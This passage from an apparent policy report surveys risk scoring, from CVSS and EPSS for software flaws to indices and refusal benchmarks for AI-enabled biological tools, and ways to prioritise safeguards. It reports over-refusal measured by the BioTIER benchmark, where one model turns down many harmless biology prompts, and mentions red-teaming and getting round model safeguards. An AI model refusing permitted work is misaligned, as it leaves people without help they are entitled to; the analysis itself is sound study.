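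Scientists disagree about how the policy will work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks it could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious diseases. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the restrictions will weaken preparation for outbreaks. A laboratory can't rebut these fears with a lower risk score, because the score leaves out the harm of stopping useful research.

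The policy places few restrictions on AI models. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. The rules apply once a funding proposal includes plans to make such a design in the laboratory. They can therefore stop a funded team from building a dangerous design, but they don't control who downloads the model that produced it. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

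### CVSS, a score for severity

Computer security has a shared catalogue of flaws, each with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Teams can't fix them all at once, so many start with those that score highest on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains this scale, which runs from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and 9.0 or more as critical.

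The basic score has two parts. Impact covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker could read data, alter it or block access to it. Exploitability covers how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something such as open a file. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the calculation is:

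Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user action

Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0, 0.22 or 0.56. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control scores 5.87 for impact. If anyone on the internet can exploit it easily and without a password, exploitability adds 3.89, and the total rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker needs physical access to the machine, exploitability falls to 0.91 and the total to 6.8. CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, replaces the formula with a lookup table based on expert rankings.

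Exploitability measures how easy an attack would be, not how likely it is, because the basic score leaves out whether criminals are interested in the software.

*99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (Heaton, 2026) compared the scores with records of real attacks. Attackers had used 626 of the 54,012 flaws rated critical, or 1.2%. The score still carries some information, since critical flaws made up about 13% of the 400,837 flaws analyzed and 36% of the 1,733 that attackers used. But a team that fixed only flaws scored 7 or higher (high and critical) would have missed 188 of the exploited flaws, about one in nine. Heaton used current scores, which people often raise after an attack, so the scores teams had when deciding what to fix may have been less accurate.

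### EPSS, a forecast that events can test

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a machine learning model trained on past attacks to identify which features tend to be associated with exploitation, such as the type of flaw, the software's maker and whether working attack code is public. EPSS updates its estimates daily.

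FIRST tested both scores on 139,473 flaws as they stood on 1 October 2023. Over the next 30 days, its data partners saw attackers try to exploit 3,852 of them. Two simple rules for choosing what to fix gave these results:

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught (coverage) | Share of chosen flaws that were exploited (efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
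| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule required about a twentieth as much work as the CVSS rule, but it missed 1,417 exploited flaws, compared with 686 for the CVSS rule. Lowering the EPSS threshold would catch more of them but require more work. No threshold is right for everyone, because a hospital may be willing to fix far more harmless flaws than a small shop would to avoid one break-in.

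This is a fair test of EPSS but not of CVSS as a measure of severity, since it counts attacks rather than damage. A flaw with a 20% chance of exposing harmless data should usually wait behind one with a 5% chance of shutting down an intensive care unit. The results also depend on what counts as exploitation. FIRST's partners recorded more than twice as many exploited flaws in a month as Heaton found in the whole record, because their sensors pick up attempts, while Heaton counted only confirmed attacks. EPSS is trained on the same kind of sensor data that FIRST used to test it, so attacks that the sensors miss are absent from both the training data and the test data.

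The directive on security updates from CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, has federal agencies set priorities using four questions instead of a combined score. They ask whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), an agency has three days to fix the flaw. Two people are fairly likely to give the same answers, and each answer helps the team decide what to do.

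### What the 1.4% figure means

The number of known security flaws has risen sharply because AI is good at finding them. Cornelißen reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. That is more than twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the flaws to AI-assisted research (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for the year, equal to about 1.4% of the new flaws it counted.

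The 1.4% is a ratio of two separate counts, not the chance that attackers will use any given new flaw. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws, and it divided that count by the number of flaws published in the same period (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). Some of the 495 may be much older. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck (2026) added to its catalogue in 2025, only 47.7% had 2025 numbers.

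Attackers have also had little time to exploit many of the newest flaws. The median gap between publication and exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, so a flaw published in November could easily be added to the catalogue in the new year.

The danger can grow even if attackers keep using 1.4% of flaws, because doubling the number of flaws would double the number exploited. Knowing that AI found a flaw also doesn't help much in predicting whether attackers will use it. In the half-year report, attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall share.

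### Applying these methods to AI in science

A laboratory can measure coverage and efficiency for its more common failures. Suppose it retests 1,000 compounds that its toxicity predictor passed and finds 20 harmful ones. A second model, meant to catch the predictor's mistakes, had flagged 50 of the compounds, including 15 of the harmful ones. The second model's coverage is 75% (15 of 20) and its efficiency is 30% (15 of 50). The laboratory can then decide whether catching 15 harmful compounds justifies 35 false alarms, and repeat the test whenever it updates either model.

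Catastrophic misuse produces too few outcomes to train a predictive model like EPSS, which had data on 3,852 exploited software flaws from a single month. If the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic stayed constant, it would take about 200 years without one to rule out, with 95% confidence, even the biosecurity experts' highest median estimate of 1.5%, and the AI models being assessed would be obsolete long before then.

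Even a forecast as accurate as EPSS would produce mostly false alarms for something as rare as serious misuse of research. In FIRST's test, the 10% rule caught 63% of the exploited flaws and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. Suppose one in 100,000 research projects led to serious misuse, and a screening tool performed equally well. For every 100,000 projects, it would flag about 960 harmless ones and have a 63% chance of catching the dangerous one. That many false alarms might be acceptable if a flag led to a short conversation with a safety officer, but not if it ended the project.

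The possible losses differ too. A company can usually protect itself against a software flaw by installing a patch after the first attacks on other people's systems, but the first successful misuse of a pathogen could itself be catastrophic. Ranking by probability alone, as the EPSS rule does, would put such a risk behind thousands of everyday errors.

Laboratories and AI companies could collect data on events that occur earlier and more often than catastrophes, such as blocked requests for dangerous information, suspicious DNA orders, and attempts to enter a laboratory's systems. They would need to agree on definitions, since AI failures in science have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. With such data, they could identify which safeguards stop the early steps of misuse. The data would be weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a model trained on blocked requests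 might mainly learn to recognise harmless requests, such as those from curious students.

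## Scoring AI-enabled biological tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools rates models by how much they could contribute to misuse, so it doesn't depend on a record of past attacks. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in September 2025. It covers specialised models trained on biological data, not chatbots. Developers can build many of them with modest computing power.

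### From 1,131 tools to 57

The index has six steps, which Zakaria (2026) of RAND Europe sets out in the slides *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team first defined eight categories. The uses in this table are illustrative:

| Category | An ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Designing harmless viruses that carry a gene therapy into cells |
| Protein engineering | Designing an enzyme that still works in hot water |
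| Small biomolecule design | Proposing molecules that might become drugs |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Planning the edits that let yeast make a medicine |
| Pathogen property prediction | Estimating whether a new strain will respond to existing drugs |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Choosing which part of a virus a vaccine should target |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Working out which farm animals could catch a disease |
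| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Planning a laboratory robot's next round of tests |

In the second step, the team searched for tools in these categories. They found 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through expert suggestions, and 45 through targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. About one in five came from outside the literature search. All three methods could still miss a tool that a company builds for its own use and publishes nothing about.

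In the third step, the team shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities. It then chose 57 of them as a "minimal set" to cover a range of tasks, model designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

The fourth step was an analysis of the whole field, including when and where the tools appeared. Developers in 76 countries had produced the 1,131 tools, and the 57 finalists came from 24 countries. Most of the finalists were less than 18 months old at the time of the research.

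In the last two steps, the team rated each finalist and worked out a composite score. One part of the rating covers capabilities relevant to misuse. The other covers maturity and availability, or how well developed the tool is and how easily someone could get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two bands:

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 | What it calls for |
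|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Follow-up, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | Nothing immediate |

### Reading the results

The share of tools rated red applies only to the hand-picked set that the team rated, not to biological tools in general. The 13 red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 that the team found, but that figure is also misleading because nobody rated 1,074 of them. The team chose which tools to rate for variety, so it may have left close relatives of the red tools unrated on its shortlist of 310. If each red tool had two such relatives, 39 tools on the shortlist would deserve a red rating.

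The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share of red tools that are open source at 61.5%, which corresponds to eight of the 13. With so few tools, changing whether one counts as open source would move the figure to 54% or 69%. Availability also counts towards the rating, which raises the share because open tools are more likely to be rated red than equally capable restricted ones. Finding out whether developers are careless with their most dangerous tools would require comparing openness with the capability rating alone.

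A composite score can also hide why a tool is worrying. Suppose a team rated capability and availability from 1 to 4 and multiplied the ratings (an illustrative rule, not the index's own). A very capable tool that only one company can use would score 4 × 1 = 4, and a modest tool with a few dozen users would score 2 × 2 = 4. If both tools were put on a public website, the first would score 16 and the second 8. The first tool needs good computer security now, but the shared score of 4 doesn't show that.

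The index doesn't estimate how many people want to misuse a tool, or weigh the harm against the benefits. Zakaria recommends adding threat modelling and cost–benefit analysis to future assessments. She also recommends urgent in-depth tests of the priority tools, including red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results. Because the index is meant to help choose tools for such tests, a red rating is best read as a high priority for testing, not as a finding that the tool has made an attack more likely.

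That distinction helps explain why the index appears to conflict with a late 2024 review of the evidence by Peppin and colleagues, which suggested that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. They looked for evidence that tools had already raised the risk, whereas the index rates what a tool could contribute. Their review is also old for a field in which most of the leading tools had appeared within 18 months.

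### Scoring the change and the person making it

The same protein design model might help one user improve a washing powder and another make a toxin. RAND's risk-scoring tool for AI-enabled biological design, published in February 2026, deals with this by starting from the biological change the user wants to make. It covers only selected changes to viruses, so it can't show that a model is safe in other areas of biology.

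Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe the method as having two components. One scores the risk factors of the change, meaning what it would do to the virus. The other scores the capacity of the actor, which takes in the skill the work demands and how far AI lowers that demand. In this illustrative case, all the scores run from 1 to 5:

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
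| Effect of the change | 5 | 3 |
| Skill needed without AI | 5 | 4 |
| Skill needed with AI | 4 | 1 |

Change A would be more harmful, but AI has done much more to make change B feasible. Which one deserves attention first depends on how much each step in the scores represents. If each step in the effect score stands for ten times as much harm, A would do 100 times as much damage as B, and B would be the larger risk only if more than 100 times as many people were likely to carry it out. A team that multiplied the scores would miss this, because ordinal scales rank levels without measuring the differences between them.

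The two components suit different decisions. A government deciding which capabilities to test for before a model's release could start with the effect score, which should change slowly because it concerns biology. The skill score could help it decide when to test again, because a new model can make that score outdated in a few months.

The skill score is also the harder of the two to support with evidence. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, models that beat most experts on written questions did not measurably help novices finish the work. A scorer who lowered the required skill from 4 to 1 based only on written tests could badly overstate the danger. It would be better to score planning and bench work separately and specify which of them AI has made easier.

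### Lists of capabilities and signs of change

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu et al., 2025) focuses on what models can do instead of rating tools one at a time, which would require starting again with each new release. A list of worrying capabilities applies to any model, including future ones, and evaluators can use it to decide what to test for. Existing tests range from automated questions to randomised trials with human participants.

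A list of capabilities, like a list of dangerous pathogens, can't include what nobody has thought of. It also doesn't show which of two models with the same capability is more dangerous. The availability part of the Global Risk Index would distinguish between them if, for example, a university group kept one on its own server and put the other online with a tutorial.

Pannu and colleagues also say that models are limited by a shortage of data on what proteins and genes do. Biologists have plenty of data on their sequences and static structures. Automated laboratories could ease the shortage by running many experiments cheaply. Some of these laboratories are "cloud labs", which researchers pay to use remotely.

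The National Academies' 2025 report also takes this bottleneck into account. The committee applied its 2018 framework to AI and measured "capability uplift", which *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) explains as the ways AI-enabled tools increase or change biosecurity risks. The committee looked for uplift at each stage of the design-build-test-learn cycle. An AI tool that greatly speeds up design may add little to the overall risk if building and testing are as slow as before.

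The committee did not assess intent, and it recommended an "if–then" strategy instead of a score. If someone collects a certain kind of dataset, the government should watch for the capability that a model trained on it might gain, and reassess the risk if that capability appears. Training data come before the model, so this can give earlier warning than rating a finished tool. There will be false alarms, since many datasets never lead to a dangerous model, but monitoring takes few resources and doesn't restrict anyone's research.

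RAND has since developed the idea for biological tools in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), which links specific capabilities and risk thresholds to policy responses. It starts from the premise that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools. A threshold works only if someone can tell when a tool has crossed it. "The model can design useful proteins" would be a poor threshold because useful proteins include both detergent enzymes and poisons, and because it doesn't specify how often the designs must work.

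### The same tool in different hands

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI into risk tiers by capability, accessibility and possible consequences, but the tier also depends on context. Protein design, for example, is in the moderate tier but becomes a leading concern when the user also has access to synthesis. The paper offers its tiers as a "coordinating heuristic" for governance, not a validated scoring system. This limit is sensible, but users who see the tiers in a coloured table may still treat them as validated scores.

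Context matters most to a biorisk manager, the person who decides what controls a laboratory needs. Suppose two groups at a university want to use the same red-rated tool. One is designing enzymes to digest plastic, and the other is studying a dangerous virus in a high-security laboratory. The manager can't make the tool less capable or less available, but can check the projects, the people, the materials and the places where results will go. A score for the tool covers none of these. If the manager treated both groups alike because of the red rating, the enzyme group would face pointless restrictions, or the virus group would face too few.

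Many AI-enabled tools also do not help produce or deliver a biological agent. A short description of each tool would therefore be more useful to the manager than its colour. It would cover what the tool produces, how reliable the output is and which later steps still need a specialist.

*Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* adds that frameworks in this field differ greatly in the risks and consequences they cover and in how well they balance risk against benefit. Some also lack input from experts in AI or in biology. A virologist may take a developer's claims about a model at face value, while a computer scientist may not know that a predicted protein often fails in the laboratory. Both errors exaggerate the danger, so averaging the two ratings wouldn't correct them.

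### Ratings that outsiders can't check

The Global Risk Index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate precaution. To find out which laws apply to such tools, they built a substitute list from public data on 361 protein engineering models, which they describe in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon. They could assign only 103 of these models to a country, and some influential models were missing because the database left them out or classed them as general-purpose. Their list may therefore overlap only partly with the tools that the index rated.

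The team had good reason not to publish a list of the most dangerous tools. It would have saved malicious users the work of finding them, and nobody could then have cut off access to the eight or so that are open source. But if the team overrated a tool because it misread a paper, the other specialists who would be most likely to notice can't see the rating. A developer whose tool is rated red may not know that it needs safeguards unless someone contacts them privately.

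An independent check wouldn't require publishing the names. A second team with permission to see the list could rate the same 57 tools without knowing the first team's results, and the two teams could publish how often they agreed. That figure would need careful reading. If both teams put 13 tools in red, 15 in amber and 29 in neither, but did so at random, they would still agree on about 38% of the tools:

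(13² + 15² + 29²) ÷ 57² ≈ 0.38

Agreement on 40 of the 57 tools, or 70%, would then be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The teams should also report how many tools one team rated red and the other rated as needing no action, since those disagreements matter more than ones between red and amber.

The second team should come from outside the small group of people who produce much of this work. Barbara Del Castello of RAND is an author of the Global Risk Index, the risk-scoring tool and the paper on thresholds. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also helped to develop Marshall and colleagues' classification of biological knowledge. Agreement between these sources is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

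### The Risk Index Observatory

An index published only once soon becomes incomplete in such a young field, so RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory to keep the ratings up to date. RAND plans to use automated searches to find new tools in close to real time. A language model specialised in the subject would then read the technical descriptions and pick out the tools that experts should look at first. The public would see summaries and charts, and trusted government users would also get the detailed assessments.

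The language model would save a lot of work, but its mistakes could be hard to spot. Suppose developers release 400 new tools in a year, and experts would rate 20 of them red if they reviewed them all. A model that catches 90% of the red tools and wrongly flags 10% of the others would send the experts 18 red tools and 38 false alarms. The experts would have 56 tools to review instead of 400, but they would never see the other two red ones.

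Having experts check a random sample of the rejected tools would be a limited safeguard, because a sample of 50 of the 344 would have only a 27% chance of including either of the two missing tools. It would be more effective to set the model to flag more tools, or to have experts read about every rejected tool in the categories where a mistake would do the most harm.

The model also depends on what developers choose to write. A paper on a vaccine tool will describe vaccines, and the developers may not have considered any other use for the tool. A screening system that looks for alarming words could miss a capable tool with a bland description and flag a harmless one because its developers discussed misuse. This would penalize the developers who were most open about risk.

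RAND also plans a calculator for developers, who would enter their model's characteristics and release plans. The calculator would return a "calibrated self-assessment of risk" and point to voluntary safeguards, but it would not certify that the model is safe. Its best feature may be that developers can use it before release, when they can still choose to keep the model on a server or leave out some training data. By the time the index rates a model, its files may already be on thousands of computers.

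"Calibrated" usually means that estimates match how often things happen, as when it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Misuse of biological tools is too rare to check the calculator this way. RAND could check whether the calculator's results match experts' ratings of the same tools, which is useful but depends on the experts being right. Developers can try different answers until the score falls. This is harmless if they then change the model to fit the answers, but otherwise a funder or journal can't rely on the score. A funder using the calculator should ask for the answers as well as the score, and have someone check a few of them against the model.

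Experts also struggle to assess models quickly. A software company can often analyse and fix a flaw quickly, but *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that assessing a biological model may take weeks or months. If a developer releases a model openly the day its assessment starts, a red rating three months later can't restrict access to it. Others, such as the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, can still respond to the rating by strengthening their defences.

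### Agents that operate the tools

Many biological tools are hard to use. They may lack a simple interface, and users have to choose settings, format data correctly and interpret error messages. These obstacles unintentionally keep out some people who would misuse the tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, considers whether AI agents could remove these obstacles by reducing the expertise that the tools require.

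RAND tested the early stages of this in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). The study gave agents based on seven leading language models, all with web search, 61 questions about which tool to use for a task. Each question had a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. On the 32 questions that described a function, such as designing a protein, many of the models scored about 80%. All of them did worse on the 29 questions that described a biological goal and left the agent to work out what kind of tool it needed.

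Part of that drop came from models that refused to answer or had their answers blocked by a filter, which was common when a question involved some risk. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contain different questions, so the second may have been harder. Still, the comparison suggests that a person who knows which function they need would get more from these agents than one who only knows the goal.

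In two case studies, the agents had to operate real biological tools. They navigated the software and often completed the basic tasks, but most could not do so every time. Failures often came from working without supervision and from mishandling data. Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help, so even an expert might find it hard to predict which instructions would work. Lee and colleagues ran the tests entirely on computers and did not examine whether any of the designs would work.

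An agent's unreliability reduces the danger less than it might appear. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of five steps, it would finish the whole task only 33% of the time, but a user who ran it three times would have about a 70% chance of at least one success, and runs on a computer are cheap. The user would still have to recognise the successful run. A specialist can often do that by looking at the output, while a novice may have to test all three results in a laboratory, so unreliability holds back novices much more than specialists.

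The Global Risk Index rates tools one at a time, but Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when a general-purpose model plans the work or an agent automates it. A tool could be rated amber because only a few hundred specialists can run it. If an agent could run it for anyone, that reason would no longer hold, even though the tool had not changed. *The time window before biological AI spreads* suggests that the riskiest future systems may just link ordinary-looking steps, such as searching, designing, simulating and keeping records. Reviewers who examine each step separately might find nothing wrong.

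Rating every combination isn't practical, because the 57 finalists can form 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three, even before counting the choice of agent. A team could instead rate each tool twice, once as a specialist would use it and once with the best available agent operating it, and repeat only the second rating when a better agent came out. For combinations, the team could start from a few complete workflows that would worry biosecurity experts and ask which tools and agents could carry out each one.

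### General-purpose models

The index covers only models trained on biological data, so it would leave out a general-purpose model even if it could do the same work as a tool on the list. Zakaria notes that the boundaries between biological tools and general-purpose AI are blurring. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, agents based on general-purpose models could already operate a specialised tool to redesign proteins, though not reliably.

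Developers of general-purpose models often train them to refuse dangerous requests, but specialised tools rarely have any such protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% (about 11) had safeguards of any kind. Comparing a general-purpose model with a specialised tool therefore requires rating their safeguards as well as their capabilities, and considering whether users can remove those safeguards.

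Marshall and colleagues' BioTIER measures refusals in biology using 542 expert-written prompts in three groups: 249 about the most dangerous knowledge, 149 about dual-use knowledge that verified scientists should be able to get, and 144 about biology that should be open to everyone. When the user is a member of the public, models should refuse the first two groups and answer the third. Without the harmless questions in the third group, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

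Across 52 models, the share of prompts correctly refused varied by more than 90 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most reliably, turning down 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused, but it answered only 76.3% of those it should have answered. Most of the other high scorers answered over 85% of those, so a model can be strict without refusing so many harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts were deliberately close to the boundary of what should be refused, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably answer more than 76.3% of a typical biology student's questions.

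These scores measure a model's willingness to answer, not the danger its answers pose. BioTIER doesn't yet assess whether an answer is correct or useful, so a weak model that gives a confused reply to a dangerous question scores worse than a strong one that refuses. It also doesn't cover long conversations or deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards. A model's refusal score should therefore be paired with a rating of its capability, just as a specialised tool's availability is paired with its capability.

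The scores can also change without a new release. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the prompts it should refuse, up from 45.5% in May, because Google had changed its safeguards. The model lost little helpfulness. But a company can also weaken its safeguards without a new release, so a rating for a model that runs on a company's computers needs a date and regular retesting. A downloaded tool's files stay the same, and its risk changes mainly because of the agents and laboratories around it.

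## From risk scores to choices about mitigation

After rating its risks, a team still has to decide which safeguards to pay for. A rating shows how large a risk is now, but not how much of it a safeguard would remove or what the safeguard would cost, so the highest-rated risk may be a poor place to start.

### Spending by rank or by reduction

Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 10 and has managed to estimate the expected loss from three risks:

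| Risk | Expected loss now | Cost of safeguard | Reduction in expected loss | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

If the laboratory starts with the largest risk, it spends the whole budget on A and lowers its total expected loss by 5, from 44 to 39. If it instead ranks safeguards by how much they reduce expected loss per unit of cost, it can afford those for both B and C, which lowers the total by 16, to 28.

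Risk A might be the theft of a toxicity predictor, which an expensive secure server would only partly prevent. B and C might be everyday errors that a routine check would mostly catch. Paying for the check is the better choice, but it means spending nothing on A, the largest risk, which a manager may find awkward to explain to an auditor.

The estimates don't have to be very accurate, because A's safeguard would be the better choice only if it saved more than 16, over three times the figure in the table.

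Funding safeguards in order of risk works well when each one costs about the same and removes about the same share of the risk it targets. Software patches roughly meet these conditions, which is one reason security teams find forecasts like EPSS so useful. Safeguards for AI in research vary far more, from on-screen warnings to guarded buildings. A funder can therefore use a red rating for a biological tool to decide where to look first, but not to judge whether spending there would achieve much.

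A risk matrix can't supply the missing figures. In the weedkiller case, a team that judged safeguards by how much they changed the rating for a major consequence would have seen no benefit in the cell tests, even though the tests cut the yearly chance of an injury ninefold. The team couldn't rely on the order of the ratings either, since Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

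### What the example leaves out

Buying the safeguard with the best rate first can save less than another combination would when safeguards come in fixed sizes. If there were a fourth risk, D, with a safeguard that costs 6 and saves 12, or 2 per unit, the laboratory would buy that first and have 4 left, too little for B or C. It would then save 12 instead of 16. With only a handful of safeguards, a team can compare every combination it can afford.

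Some measures also reduce several risks at once. A system that logs every use of the laboratory's AI tools might cost 10 and cut A, B and C by 6 each, for a total of 18, which beats every other option for these three risks. But a team that works through its register one risk at a time would see a reduction of 6 for a cost of 10 each time, and might miss the total.

A 20% chance of losing 100 and a one in a million chance of losing 20 million have the same expected loss, 20. A laboratory may reasonably treat them differently if the second loss would be an epidemic. It could set a limit on risk that applies before it compares costs. If it capped a risk like A at 15, meeting the limit would take the whole budget and give up 11 units of savings. That may be justified if the limit protects against a catastrophe, but it would not be if A were a run of spoiled samples.

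The total also doesn't reflect who bears the loss. If A falls on the trial workers while B and C fall on the laboratory, spending on B and C protects the people who control the budget. A team can correct for this with weights like those it might use to combine stakeholders' ratings. If harm to the workers counts *w* times as much as harm to the laboratory, A's safeguard saves 5*w* and becomes the better choice when *w* is above 3.2.

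### Starting from the safeguards

Another approach is to list the possible safeguards first and rank those. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, collected proposals for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks and arranged them along the steps such an attack would require. They then judged each proposal by how feasible it was and how much impact it would have. Seven strategies, containing twelve separate measures, came out as priorities:

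| Strategy | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Unlearning and information removal (five measures) | Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, or removing it |
| Filters for biological design tools | Blocking dangerous requests and results |
| AI agents for biosecurity | Using AI for defensive work |
| Safety bug bounties | Paying outsiders who report weaknesses in safeguards |
| Enforcement of existing protections | Making sure that rules on materials and equipment work |
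| Biosurveillance and attribution | Noticing an outbreak early and tracing who caused it |
| Checks before DNA synthesis | Reviewing records of how someone designed a sequence before making it |

Ranking measures by impact and feasibility is closer to deciding how to spend a budget than listing risks is, because impact is the reduction in risk and feasibility depends partly on cost. But feasibility also includes the chance that anyone will carry out the measure. A filter that would cut a risk by 5 and has a 90% chance of adoption has an expected reduction of 4.5. A new international inspection scheme that would cut the risk by 12 but has a 30% chance of adoption has an expected reduction of 3.6. The filter ranks first, although the scheme would reduce the risk much more if it were adopted.

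Feasibility can also change. A new law might raise the scheme's chance of adoption to 50%, which would raise its value to 6 and put it ahead of the filter. A team that discards infeasible options should record what made each one infeasible, much as the National Academies' committee recorded the bottlenecks behind its ratings.

A safeguard's drawbacks include the useful research it prevents. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, weighs this drawback for managed access, in which developers control who can use a tool, usually by keeping it on their own servers. Developers can then monitor requests and stop people from altering the model. But university groups build many of these tools, and Rivera argues that most couldn't afford to run such a system. Managed access also makes it harder for other scientists to improve a tool. Because security experts haven't specified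 clearly enough which threats matter, developers can't tell which tools need managed access or whom to admit.

Rivera concludes that managed access is probably not the most appropriate safeguard for the tools of 2025, but that later tools could justify it. This conclusion depends heavily on who pays for managed access. Rivera recommends that America's national laboratories expand the computing facilities that could host high-risk models. If they did, managed access would cost a university group less and reduce risk by the same amount, so it would rank higher among the safeguards.

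If a developer plans to release a model openly, Rivera expects the most robust safeguards to be those in place before release, since nobody can monitor the copies afterwards. A filter that looks cheap and effective on a company's server may therefore provide very little protection in a downloadable version of the same model.

### Portfolios and the people who carry them out

A ranked list of safeguards still treats each one separately. Suppose controls on access to a model and checks on the sale of materials would each, on their own, stop 50 of every 100 misuse attempts. Together they would stop 75, not 100, if they work independently, and fewer if the people who get past the first measure are also the best at getting past the second.

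Other measures only work together. Reviewers can't check a design record before DNA synthesis unless the design tools keep one, so a team that ranked the two measures separately might fund the review and leave out the record-keeping.

RAND has approached this by developing portfolios of safeguards. In January 2026, it held a two-day workshop in Washington with the organisation Helena for 22 participants, including AI researchers, biosecurity experts, ethicists and people from industry. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), published in May, describes how small teams worked on different parts of the chain of risk, such as the abilities of AI models, weak points in supply chains, and gaps in governance. The participants identified what would have to happen before their proposals could work, how the proposals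 might fail and what they would sacrifice. They also drafted preliminary plans for carrying them out and set out who would be responsible.

These details are often more useful than a more precise score. A risk register might list DNA order screening as a measure that would reduce a risk from high to medium, but the risk will stay high if no one is responsible for paying for the screening. Naming the responsible party also shows a laboratory which measures it can carry out itself, such as keeping logs and checking its own staff, and which it can't, such as running a national disease surveillance system.

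A two-day workshop is a good way to generate ideas, but it doesn't test them well. Twenty-two participants can't represent everyone who would pay for the measures or be affected by them, and their estimates of what would work are still judgements.

RAND followed this in August with a report on nine layers of protection. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the layers limit access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying. They are meant to reinforce one another, and they involve government, scientists, public health agencies and technology companies.

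The report treats preparation for an outbreak as a form of deterrence. A stock of vaccines lowers the severity of an attack, and it also lowers the likelihood if it makes an attack look less worthwhile. A team that included only one of these effects in its risk ratings would undervalue the vaccines. Deterrence depends on attackers knowing and caring about the preparations, and there is little evidence on either.

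Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that most of the dangerous capability thresholds had not yet been crossed. Guerra was more concerned about openly available tools and data, including those from universities, than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already restrict. Closing off the open resources could slow the search for cures, so Guerra favours tiered access that lets legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets. Rivera also supports tiers for risky data, but warns that developers of biological tools are already short of data compared with developers of language models.

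These sources agree partly because they share authors. Attal-Juncqua contributed to Dettman and colleagues' paper and the workshop report, Guerra worked on the workshop report and the August report, and Rivera interviewed Guerra.

### An order of steps for biomedical researchers

Most researchers have a single project that someone might misuse, rather than a portfolio to manage. *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for such projects. It came out of Stanford's work on misuse in biomedicine, which began with the university's Ethics and Society Review.

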